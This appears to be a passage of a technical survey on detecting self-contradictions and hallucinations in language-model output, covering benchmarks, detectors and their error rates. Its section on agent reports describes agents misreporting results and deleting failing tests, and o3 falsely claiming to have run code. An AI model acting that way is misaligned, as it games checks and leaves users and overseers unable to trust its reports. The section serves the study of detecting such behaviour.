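Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much a reader may assume beyond what the document states. One claim refers to a football team as the "Red Devils", while the document only mentions "United". A reader may reject the claim unless they know that this is Manchester United's nickname. In other cases, the document gives a surname and the claim gives a full name, or the claim rounds 1000.3 to 1000. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) argues that benchmarks should put such cases in a separate category, which it calls "Out-Dependent", and reports that a substantial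 share of the sentences in model-written summaries belong there.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the detectors. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth of nine, behind o1 and two open models it had seemed to outperform. The corrections had the largest effect on the dataset of CNN news articles, where the number of claims labeled unsupported in the sample fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore's six-point lead was measured on the uncorrected version of that dataset, so some of the lead could reflect agreement with faulty labels.

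However, the correction has its own bias. Seo and colleagues inspected a label only if a language model's verdict differed from it, so they could move labels towards the models' verdicts but never away from them. Mistakes that people and models shared stayed in the data. The researchers excluded the four models used in the search from the ranking, but similar models from the same companies remained, and these probably share some of the same tendencies. FaithLens and its competitors were tested on this corrected data, which may favour language models over older kinds of checker.

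The way test examples were selected also explains some very low scores. *FaithBench* (2024) reports balanced accuracies close to 50% for nearly every detector, including 56% for GPT-4o and 55% for the best small MiniCheck model. Its articles were chosen because detectors often disagreed about their summaries, so these scores reflect the hardest cases rather than typical ones. The 84.0% for o3-mini is on the same collection, but with a prompt that includes hallucinations people had already marked.

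Older measures agree with each other even less. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that common hallucination scores correlated weakly or not at all with one another on two datasets, and that one of them did well on another test mainly because it flagged almost everything. Researchers often label test data with ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE matched human judgement poorly, while an LLM judge came much closer.

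The best recent judges agree with a human annotator only somewhat less than a second human does. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two human annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 on 300 answers. With the prompt that distinguished contradiction from absence, GPT-5.4's agreement with the main annotator ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.76, depending on which model had written the answers. A longer prompt with more detailed rules did not consistently improve agreement. But the references for these answers were only a few words long, so the annotator could read them very quickly. Nobody has a comparable figure for a 300-page report, partly because human labels would be much harder to obtain.

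## Checking a model against its own earlier statements

The inquiry's report was complete before the model read it, but when the context is the model's own output, each new statement adds to the text that later statements must agree with. A conversation with *n* statements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, which is 780 pairs for 40 statements and 19,900 for 200.

The inquiry report also has some authority, because investigators presumably checked its dates against records. A model's earlier statement came from the same source as its later one, so a conflict between them gives no reason to prefer either. Fiction is an exception, because the earlier statement establishes what is true in the story. If a character has blue eyes in chapter one, green eyes in chapter eight are a mistake. In a factual conversation, the later statement is often the better one, since it may draw on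 more information or correct an error.

### Contradiction, correction and change

Two statements by the same model can differ for several reasons, only some of which are faults. The examples below come from an imagined conversation about the plant.

| What happened | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The fire broke out on 28 April." Ten turns later: "The fire broke out on 5 May." | The model made both statements in its own voice about the same event, and withdrew neither. |
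| Correction | "The fire broke out on 5 May." Later: "I gave the wrong date. It was 28 April." | The later statement withdraws the earlier one, and the model keeps to the new date. |
| Update | "The repair cost £4,000." The user pastes in the final invoice. "The repair cost £6,500." | Relevant information arrived between the two statements. |
| Change over time | "The plant is closed." A month later: "The plant is open." | With a date added to each statement, both can be true. |
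| Role-play | "The valve was faulty." Then, in a play the user asked for, the manager declares, "The valve was perfect." | The conflict disappears when the frame is restored: "In the play, the manager says the valve was perfect." |

A detector that is given only the two sentences can't apply most of these tests. The two fire dates in the correction are incompatible, so an NLI model would correctly label them a contradiction. The detector needs the words "I gave the wrong date" to recognise the correction, and the user's message with the invoice to recognise the update.

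Suppose the model switches from 5 May to 28 April without comment. The new date is right, but the user now has two dates and no way to choose between them, so flagging the change is still useful. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, likewise describes good behaviour as requiring an assistant to flag genuine changes in position.

Nobody takes a line in a play as the model's opinion, but a press statement written at a user's request is a borderline case of role-play. MASK counts a false one as a lie because people take press statements as true.

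Treating every change of answer as a fault would reward models for keeping their first answer regardless of new evidence. In one task from *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as evidence arrived over four to six turns, and they rarely revised their first guess. A model that never changes its answer passes every check for self-contradiction, even if its first guess was wrong.

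### Comparing utterances in a dialogue

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson et al., 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset of dialogues in which the last utterance may contradict something the same speaker said earlier. Crowd workers wrote the contradictions, and a separate test set contained conversations between people and chatbots. The paper compared two kinds of detector. One read the whole dialogue at once. The other paired the last utterance with each earlier one by the same speaker and kept the highest probability of contradiction, which is the same rule used for contradictions in the sentence matrix.

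The whole-dialogue detector did slightly better on the dialogues by crowd workers, but the pairwise detector generalised better to the chatbot conversations. A model that sees the whole dialogue can probably learn more cues besides the contradiction itself, such as how crowd workers tend to phrase a contradictory last line, which won't help with a chatbot's mistakes. Nie and colleagues also made dialogues consistent by deleting the earlier utterances that the last one contradicted. The pairwise detector was more robust to this change, because the conflicting pair was no longer there to flag.

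A detector that compares statements in pairs misses conflicts that appear only when three or more statements are considered together. It may also misread an utterance such as "No, never", which means little without the question before it.

Wen, Li and colleagues later trained larger models on the task in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024). They had ChatGPT write 6,130 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts themselves, for example by saying that they can't eat spicy food and later that they eat it every day. Before training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters flagged 96% of the contradictory dialogues in the test set, but its accuracy of 49.9% implies that it also flagged about nine in ten of the consistent ones. Training raised its accuracy to 96.9%. This figure may overstate how well it detects contradictions, because the consistent dialogues came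 from two older public datasets and a model could partly separate the groups by recognising ChatGPT's style. The dialogues are also short, averaging 46.5 words.

### When only a qualifier shifts

The conflict about spicy food is easy to see when the two sentences are side by side. Tang and colleagues wanted flaws that a capable assistant might produce and a quick reader would miss. In their self-contradictions, a later turn shifts a qualifier or reframes an earlier claim that was correct. For example, an assistant might say in its second turn that the engineers had replaced the valves in the east wing only, then explain in its fifth turn why a plant with new valves could still catch fire. The later statement doesn't directly negate the earlier one, but it implies that the whole plant had new valves.

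Each test item in RankJudge is a pair of conversations, written by GPT-5.5, about the same machine-learning papers, biomedical research or company filings. One conversation has a single flawed turn, with one of seven types of flaw, including self-contradiction, evasion and fabricated answers. The instructions to GPT-5.5 require the flawed turn to match the others in tone and length. In the other conversation, the assistant handles a similar situation correctly. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. For conversations of five turns, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right (2 × 5 × 7 combinations).

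The researchers generated 132 pairs with a self-contradiction. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the plan for each pair and checked whether the flaw appeared only in the intended turn and whether the documents supported every other claim. Of the 96 pairs that passed, 94 had some but not all of the 21 judges fully right, so the contradictions were neither obvious nor impossible to find. By comparison, all the judges had the same result on 52 of the 156 pairs with a fabricated answer. The researchers then removed pairs that people had marked as faulty and the most difficult 5% of the whole collection, where faulty labels were most common, which left 88 self-contradictions.

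They ranked the judges on a scale borrowed from chess, where

odds that a judge is right = 10^((judge's rating − pair's rating) / 400)

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867, while gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, scored 762. The 92-point lead means that Gemini's odds of judging a given pair correctly were about 1.7 times GPT-5.5's. The ranking combines all seven types of flaw, so the best judge overall may not be the best at contradictions. Weak judges overused the evasion label by up to 42 percentage points.

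The ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, it rose from 11th place to third, while GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. A model may be better at recognising flaws that resemble those it would produce itself when writing, say, a disorganised answer. Anyone who uses the same model to plant and detect contradictions will probably overestimate how well it detects them in other text.

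### Stories of several thousand words

A model has more chances to contradict itself in a long story than in a short chat. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. o4-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the prompts from material in seven public collections. In 751 of the prompts, the model being tested gets only a minimal premise. The others ask it to continue an opening (432), expand an outline (422) or connect a given beginning and ending (395).

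The researchers sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates; conflicting durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | conflicting memories; knowledge a character couldn't have; unexplained changes in skill; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | broken rules of the story's world; violated social norms with no consequences; conflicting geography |
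| Facts and details | changed appearance; confused names; mismatched numbers |
| Narration and style | confused point of view; inconsistent tone; shifts in style |

Several of these are not contradictions as this reference uses the term. An abandoned plot line may be bad writing, but it doesn't make two statements in the story incompatible.

The researchers also built a detector, ConStory-Checker, which uses o4-mini and works in four stages:

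1. The model scans the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions, the type of error and an explanation.
4. It puts the results in a standard format, so that a person can look up the quotations.

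Extracting passages first avoids comparing every pair of sentences in the story.

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li, Guo and colleagues calculate the number of errors per 10,000 words in each story, then average over all the stories. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
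| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long and far shorter than the prompts requested. Most models made more errors when given only a premise than in the other three tasks. Errors of fact and detail were the most common for most models, followed by errors of timeline and plot. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the table.

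The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. If every pair of statements were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the errors, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. The slower growth may mean that models mostly contradict a few central facts, or that the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

The distance between two contradictory passages depends on the type of error. The passages are on average 31% of the story apart in a geographical contradiction and 30% apart in a conflict of dates. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,700 words, or seven pages of the inquiry report. For confusions of point of view, the average gap is only 5%. The researchers report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through the story, but for six of the seven subtypes whose positions they publish, the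 average position is between 12% and 41%. Two passages chosen at random would on average be 33% and 67% of the way through, so the errors found are unusually early. Models may make more errors early in a story, or o4-mini may be better at finding errors there.

For two small Qwen models, the researchers also measured how uncertain the model was about each token it wrote. They used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

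where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th candidate for the next token. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and rises as the probabilities even out. It was 12% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. The researchers suggest using high entropy as a signal to run a check. But erroneous passages probably contain more names, dates and numbers than average, and these are hard to predict even when they are right. Comparing them with correct passages of the same kind would be a fairer test.

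### How far to trust the story checker

To test the checker, the ConStory researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories by a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its flags matched a planted error. Two professional writers of web novels did much worse, finding 14% on average according to the results table and 17% according to the text. However, they finished all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar per story. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent less than five minutes on each story, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

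The checker's 88% precision probably won't carry over to ordinary stories. The test stories had five planted errors each, and precision falls when errors are rarer. The 72 flags that matched no planted error come to 0.36 per story. On benchmark stories by the same Qwen model, the checker reported only 0.27 errors per story in total. Some of the 72 may be real errors that nobody planted, but if most are false alarms, false alarms could also make up a large share of the errors reported on the benchmark.

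Two of the published examples of successful detections also seem not to be contradictions. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says "About six years". The checker takes the first statement to mean that he has been hitchhiking for ten years. But that statement dates the start to about 1990, so both are true if the conversation happens around 1996. In the other, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and remembers a night when it was full of life, which looks like an ordinary flashback. Both pairs pass the test for change over time. A third example is a real contradiction, because a character has blue eyes in one paragraph and emerald eyes matching his twin's in another.

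Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending, from mistakes. It treats the earlier passage as the standard and doesn't check whether a later one explains the difference.

### Asking for the same sentence twice

A model may be wrong about something it mentions only once, in which case its answer contains nothing to compare. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, create a second statement by having the model write each sentence again from the same context. Their method has six steps:

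1. Generate: ask a model about a subject and split its answer into sentences.
2. Extract: use a small program to turn each sentence into one or more triples of subject, relation and object.
3. Regenerate: give the same model the subject, all the sentences before the one under test, and a triple with the object left blank. The model writes one new sentence that fills the blank.
4. Judge: ask a language model to explain whether the original and new sentences contradict each other, then to answer yes or no.
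5. Revise: if the answer is yes, ask the judging model to remove the conflicting information from the original sentence and keep the rest.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the revised text, three times in all, then delete any sentence that still causes a contradiction.

For example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman "was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States". When given the preceding text and the triple (He; was born; _), it wrote that he was born in 1960. The judge found a contradiction, and the revised sentence was "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957, so both years were wrong.

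The blank in step 3 is essential. With it, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences led to a contradiction, compared with 5.1% when the model simply continued the text, which may produce a sentence about something else, and 0.2% when it rephrased the original sentence, which keeps the meaning. Asking for an explanation before the verdict raised the judge's F1 from 73% to 84%.

Mündler and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on 30 subjects. The share of sentences that led to a contradiction ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B. When ChatGPT judged its own sentences, it detected contradictions with 84% precision and 83% recall, and revising the text removed 89.5% of them. People couldn't settle 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so checking the answer against a retrieved document would probably not have helped in those cases.

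Annotators labelled both sentences non-factual in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs. If the original sentence was the non-factual one in half of the remaining pairs, about 82% of the original sentences were non-factual. That would make a contradiction strong evidence against a sentence, but "non-factual" here includes statements that the annotators couldn't find support for online. Some of these may have been true, so the share that was false is probably lower.

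The revision step can also delete true information. In one published example, ChatGPT first calls the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, then the fourth. The second claim is correct, but the revised text drops both and says only that the console came out in 2013. The researchers report that ChatGPT's revised texts retained 100.8% of the informative sentences, but they counted a sentence as informative if it didn't lead to a contradiction, so a vague sentence can easily count.

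Because each sentence is compared only with a new version of itself, the method can't find a conflict between the opening of a text and its conclusion. It also becomes expensive for long texts. Checking an average answer of 259 tokens used 79 times as many tokens as writing it. Each prompt includes everything before the sentence, so regenerating each sentence once in a text of *L* tokens, with *s* tokens per sentence, requires the model to read about

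(*L*/*s*) × (*L*/2)

tokens. For a story of 12,000 tokens with 25 tokens per sentence, that is 2.9 million, before any judging or revision.

Access to documents reduces these contradictions. On 1,500 short factual questions, the judge flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers when the model had no retrieved text and 12.7% when it did. Many of the remaining contradictions arose because the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer.

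SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), samples several complete alternative answers and scores each original sentence by how well they agree with it. Its early versions compared word frequencies, textual similarity or answers to multiple-choice questions. Mündler and colleagues found their own prompts more accurate than all three versions, both on single pairs and with 20 alternative answers. Their comparison leaves out the versions that Manakul and colleagues added later, which use an NLI model or a prompted language model. Drawing more samples finds more unstable answers but also produces more disagreement with true ones. If a model repeats a correct answer 80% of the time, a single new sample disagrees with it 20% of the time, but at least one of 20 samples disagrees 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). A detector that uses many samples therefore has to take into account the share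 that disagree.

### Conversations of up to ten million tokens

An assistant that someone uses for months accumulates far more text than a story. In *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues introduced BEAM, a benchmark of 100 generated conversations, each about 100,000 to ten million tokens long. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. One ability is detecting and reconciling inconsistent statements in widely separated turns. Another is using the latest version of a fact that has changed, so the benchmark tests contradictions and updates separately. The researchers add the contradictions to the storyline from which a model writes the user's messages, so the contradictions are mainly in what the user said.

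An LLM judge scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion in a list. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered from as much of the conversation as it could read, from five retrieved exchanges, or with a memory system that combined retrieved passages, recent turns and running notes. On the contradiction questions, no model scored above 0.053 with any method at any conversation length, though they scored between 0.27 and 0.54 on extracting facts from the shortest conversations. These models are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may do better.

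Length can't be the main explanation, because the scores on contradictions were about as low at 100,000 tokens as at ten million. The models may have answered from one of the conflicting statements without mentioning the other. This seems plausible, because on ContraDoc GPT-4 found many more contradictions after the researchers told it that one was present. The memory methods can also lose the conflict. A search may retrieve only one of the two statements, and running notes may keep only the later one. In Tavakoli and colleagues' system, a model compresses the notes to 15,000 tokens whenever they exceed 30,000. If the summary gives only one date for the repair, it no longer shows that the user once gave another.

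### An agent's report and its log

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by editing files and running programs, and usually reports to the user when it has finished. The surrounding software can log every command and its output. Unlike the model's earlier statements, these outputs don't depend on what the model claims. If the last test run shows three failures but the model reports that all tests pass, the user has good reason to believe the log.

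A detector has to compare each claim about the final state with the latest relevant log entry and check whether anything has changed since. For example, an agent might run the tests at step 40, see three failures, edit the code at step 41 and then write its report without rerunning the tests. The claim "All tests pass" is then unsupported but not contradicted, because the edit may have fixed everything. The claim "I reran the tests after the fix and they passed" contradicts the log, if the log is complete. If the agent reran the tests at step 42 and they passed, the report is right even though it conflicts with the output at step 40. The detector should also check for edits to the tests themselves, since an agent can make "All tests pass" true by deleting the ones that fail.

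Comparing a model's statements with its earlier ones doesn't require an estimate of the model's beliefs, whereas labeling the responses in Liars' Bench does. But the comparison can't show whether a contradiction is a lie or an oversight.

Some false reports describe actions that never took place. Transluce, a research organisation, found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, in some cases on a laptop outside ChatGPT, though it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

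OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates for a broader category, responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate was 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On coding tasks designed to test for this behaviour, it was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. OpenAI was assessing its own models, and a response could count as deceptive because it conflicted with the model's written reasoning, even if it agreed with the log. The rate of reports that contradict the log could therefore be lower.

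## How length, position and distractors affect detection

A 300-page report is harder to check than a single page for three reasons. It has more text to search. The evidence may be in several places, like the dates of the repair and the fire. The report also has many sentences that resemble the evidence but are irrelevant, such as those giving the inspection dates of other valves. All three problems usually get worse as a document grows, so a test that only varies document length can't show which of them causes the errors.

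### How false alarms add up

A text of 500 sentences, about 25 pages of the inquiry report, contains 124,750 pairs of sentences. A detector that compares every pair with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 125 false alarms. If the text has five real contradictions and the detector finds four, 4 of its 129 flags are correct, a precision of 3%. On the full report, with almost 18 million pairs, it would raise about 18,000 false alarms.

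Checking a single claim against the same text takes only 500 comparisons, but a detector that goes by the highest score will flag the claim if even one comparison goes wrong. With *n* comparisons, a false-positive rate *f* for each, and independent errors, the probability of wrongly flagging a sound claim is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For *f* = 1% and *n* = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Reducing it to 5% would require a detector that makes only about one error in 10,000 comparisons.

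Real errors are rarely independent. A detector that confuses two valves may make the same mistake with every sentence about them, and the wording of some claims may cause errors throughout the document. The table shows how large this effect could be in four invented cases, all with an average false-positive rate of 1% per comparison.

| How the errors fall | Chance of wrongly flagging a sound claim |
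|---|---|
| Independently across 500 sentences | 99.3% |
| In 50 groups of ten sentences, where each group is all right or all wrong | 39.5% |
| On a few claims: 10% of claims have a rate of 9.91%, the rest 0.01% | 14.4% |
| On all 500 sentences at once or on none | 1% |

Correlation can therefore turn an unusable detector into a good one, but researchers can't tell which row applies from the error rate on single pairs. They have to test the detector on sound claims and whole documents. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms. In every row, the detector makes an average of five wrong comparisons per claim, but in the lower rows these errors fall on fewer claims. The average of 125 false alarms in the 500-sentence text also holds whether or not the errors are independent.

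An LLM judge that reads the whole document and gives one verdict avoids this multiplication. But it has to find the relevant sentences itself, and sentences that resemble them can mislead it.

### Distractors that resemble the evidence

Many tests of long contexts hide a relevant sentence in unrelated text, often essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. A model can do well on such a test by noticing which sentence is out of place. Sileo built the Logic Haystacks dataset to remove this shortcut. Its distractors are sentences of the same kind as the evidence, about people with the same names and properties. The difficulty is that thousands of such sentences soon contradict each other by accident, so he used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to keep the text consistent:

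1. A program generates texts of 32 simple English sentences, each with a translation into formal logic.
2. It joins two texts, and the prover checks whether all the sentences can be true together.
3. If they can't, the prover's proof shows which sentences conflict. The program deletes one of them and checks again, until the joined text is consistent.
4. It repeats this with the joined texts, doubling their length each time, up to 4,096 sentences.
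5. It looks for a claim that the text contradicts, and the prover confirms which sentences are necessary for the contradiction.

The program makes shorter versions by keeping the evidence and a random sample of the distractors. The proof is the same whether the text has eight sentences or 2,048, so only the length and the number of distractors change. The longest texts have about 25,000 tokens, equivalent to 47 pages of the inquiry report.

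Sileo told each model that the text contradicted the claim, and asked for the numbers of the sentences that showed why. If *E* is the set of necessary sentences and *Ê* the set that the model names, the score is

|*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*E* ∪ *Ê*|

The experiment tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024. All three could almost perfectly find a single out-of-place sentence in at least 32,000 tokens of text. With realistic distractors, their scores were already falling badly at 128 sentences, or about three pages, even when one sentence was enough to contradict the claim. They did much better when the padding came from Paul Graham's essays. Gemini was far ahead of the other two only when the distractors were realistic, so a test using only the essays would have missed this large difference between the models.

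The sentences the models wrongly named often shared words with the right ones, which suggests that the models were matching vocabulary instead of checking logical implications. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did better than smaller ones, but even the 405-billion-parameter version was unreliable. In another version of the test, Sileo placed the claim among the other sentences and asked which lines contradicted each other. This was difficult even with the essays as padding. A detector looking for self-contradictions has the same task, since it isn't told which sentence to check.

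The prompt in these tests required an answer without explanation. This may have lowered the models' scores, although asking for reasoning changed little in Sileo's early trials. All the scored examples contained a contradiction, so the results don't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, tested newer models on a word puzzle that separates some of the same factors. The model has to find the one place in a list of about 128,000 tokens where five consecutive words are in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. They also tried the puzzle with words from real documents, kept in their original order, with a target of six to ten words. The models in the table used high reasoning effort.

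| Words | Decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None added | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Random | Scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Random | Next to the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real documents | None added | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real documents | Scattered | 49% | 36% | 11% |
| Real documents | Next to the target | 93% | 68% | 56% |

The decoys alone don't easily explain the collapse in the second row. The random list has about 26,000 words, and two of the 120 possible orders of five words have a single swapped pair in the middle. So the list should already contain several hundred near misses by chance, and it isn't clear why eight more would matter. With words from real documents, scattered decoys did much less damage. Grouping the decoys around the target helped in both settings, probably because the group stood out from the rest of the list. Most failures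 happened because models reached their limit of 16,000 output tokens, so a low score often means a model didn't finish its search.

When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, so that 128,000 tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even with a limit of 128,000 output tokens. Token count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has to search. In the inquiry report, a page of dates and part numbers contains many more possible conflicts than a page of narrative. The researchers also asked for the longest alphabetical run without revealing its length, so the model had to rule out every other candidate, and Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. A detector likewise has to rule out every possible conflict before it declares a document free of contradictions.

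### Near and far

The published results mostly don't show that two contradictory statements are harder to connect when they are far apart. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, studied sets of documents like those a search returns for a language model to read. They had Claude 3 Sonnet choose a statement from a document, contradict it and write a paragraph that continued from the contradiction. They added the paragraph to the same document or made it a separate document, placed near the original in the list or far from it. They then had four models classify each set by whether it contained conflicting information.

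With a basic prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet was 18.8 percentage points more accurate when the two documents were far apart. An instruction to think step by step reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Most of the other models did equally well or slightly better with the documents far apart. GPT-4 also did better on the distant contradictions in ContraDoc, though these were probably of easier types.

Contradictions within one document were the hardest to find, with a best accuracy of 46%, compared with 89% for contradictions between two documents. Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking one for consistency. The prompt may be partly responsible, because models had to say whether "the documents contain conflicting information", which could mean conflicts between documents.

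Longer contradictory passages were slightly harder to detect. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 61.8% for passages of up to 50 words to 53.4% for passages of 151 to 200 words. The extra words seem to have made the contradictory statement less noticeable, even though they continue from it. Models also tended to detect contradictions of a document's most important statement more easily than contradictions of its least important one.

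The best detector in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, had 95% precision but only 57% recall. Its precision was high partly because 62.5% of the document sets in the test contained a contradiction. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent sets. If only one set in 20 contained a contradiction, its precision would be about 38%.

### One contradiction in 100,000 words

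A strong recent judge can find an explicit contradiction across the length of a novel. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested whether the judge they used to evaluate generated stories got worse as the stories grew. They inserted two plainly contradictory statements into stories of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words. The later statement was always in roughly the last 10,000 words. The earlier one was just before that final stretch, halfway through the preceding text or in the opening chapter, so the two could be up to about 101,000 words apart. The test used 120 stories with a contradiction and 24 controls, in which the two inserted statements were consistent.

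The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them in the right category, such as timeline or characterisation. Neither the length of the story nor the distance between the contradictory statements made a measurable difference. Length made a large difference in an earlier trial with a weaker judge, which Wan and Chen don't name. That judge found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 to 100,000.

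This recall came with false positives. The judge reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 6 of the 24 consistent control stories (25%). With so few controls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. The judge flagged an error of some type in 19 of the 24, mostly because the inserted text disrupted the style. It may therefore have detected some of the contradictory insertions by their style too, before comparing them with any other text.

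Wan and Chen caution that their inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous, and that the experiment doesn't show how well the judge finds subtle contradictions that arise naturally. Each pair also shared a marker that appeared nowhere else in the story, so that a program could recognise it in the judge's output. This marker makes the earlier statement much easier to locate than in the inquiry report, where nothing similar links pages 12 and 241.

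Finding one contradiction is also easier than listing all of them. Before the experiment, Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro report every contradiction in stories by an earlier version of their system. It reported an average of 3.7 per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest, but the model reported only two and a half times as many contradictions in them. Wan and Chen attribute this to the model failing to list everything in a long text, though the longer stories might also have had fewer errors per page.

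They solved this by having the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions whose later statement falls in roughly the last 10,000 words. This keeps the number of errors to list manageable while letting the judge use everything that came before. To check an entire novel this way, a detector would have to repeat the process for each stretch of 10,000 words. For a novel of 100,000 words, that means reading 10,000 + 20,000 + … + 100,000 = 550,000 words, five and a half times as many as in a single pass.

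### Contradictions that need several passages

If a detector independently finds each of the two pages needed for the valve claim with probability 0.9, it finds both 81% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, it finds both only 36% of the time. Checking every combination of sentences also quickly becomes impractical, because a text of 500 sentences has 20.7 million groups of three.

When Sileo's examples required two pieces of evidence instead of one, all three models did much worse, and none scored above 20% in texts of 1,024 sentences. An answer that names one right sentence and one wrong one scores one third, so if a model always names two sentences, an average of 20% or less means that at least 40% of its answers included neither of the right ones. Part of the difficulty may be working out what the two sentences imply together, but at this length the models often failed to find even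 one of them.

Gokul and colleagues also generated sets in which two documents conflict only because of a third. In their example, one document says that the Smith family always holidays in the tropics in winter, another that the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter, and a third that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. Models detected these conflicts less reliably than direct contradictions between two documents. The labels are doubtful, however. The Smiths could ski near home without taking a second holiday, and human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 such sets, compared with 84 of 100 examples of the other two kinds.

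A model can miss a contradiction even when there is very little text to search. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 models with publicly available weights a chain of rules with made-up names, such as "If A then B" and "If B then C". Seven were instruction-tuned models, expected to answer directly, and nine were reasoning models, which usually write out intermediate steps first. Most could follow a chain of 128 rules almost perfectly, and adding up to 128 irrelevant rules reduced accuracy only gradually. The irrelevant rules used names that never appeared in the chain, so they were easier to ignore than Sileo's distractors.

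The researchers then used a chain of only five rules and added a statement that contradicted its third link. In the simplest version, the prompt contained:

- five rules leading from A to F
- one irrelevant rule
- the fact that A holds
- the statement that C is false

The model had to say whether F was true, false or indeterminate. A implies B and B implies C, so the premises contradict each other, and Islam and colleagues counted "indeterminate" as correct. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that answer, and the other gave it once in 320 attempts. These seven models usually answered "true", as if the statement about C weren't there. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

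These scores may understate how often the models noticed the conflict. The models were not instructed to answer "indeterminate" if the premises were inconsistent, and in classical logic inconsistent premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. Still, the results are a reason not to expect a model to mention a contradiction unprompted. A model that can combine 128 rules when the question requires it may overlook a conflict among four short statements.

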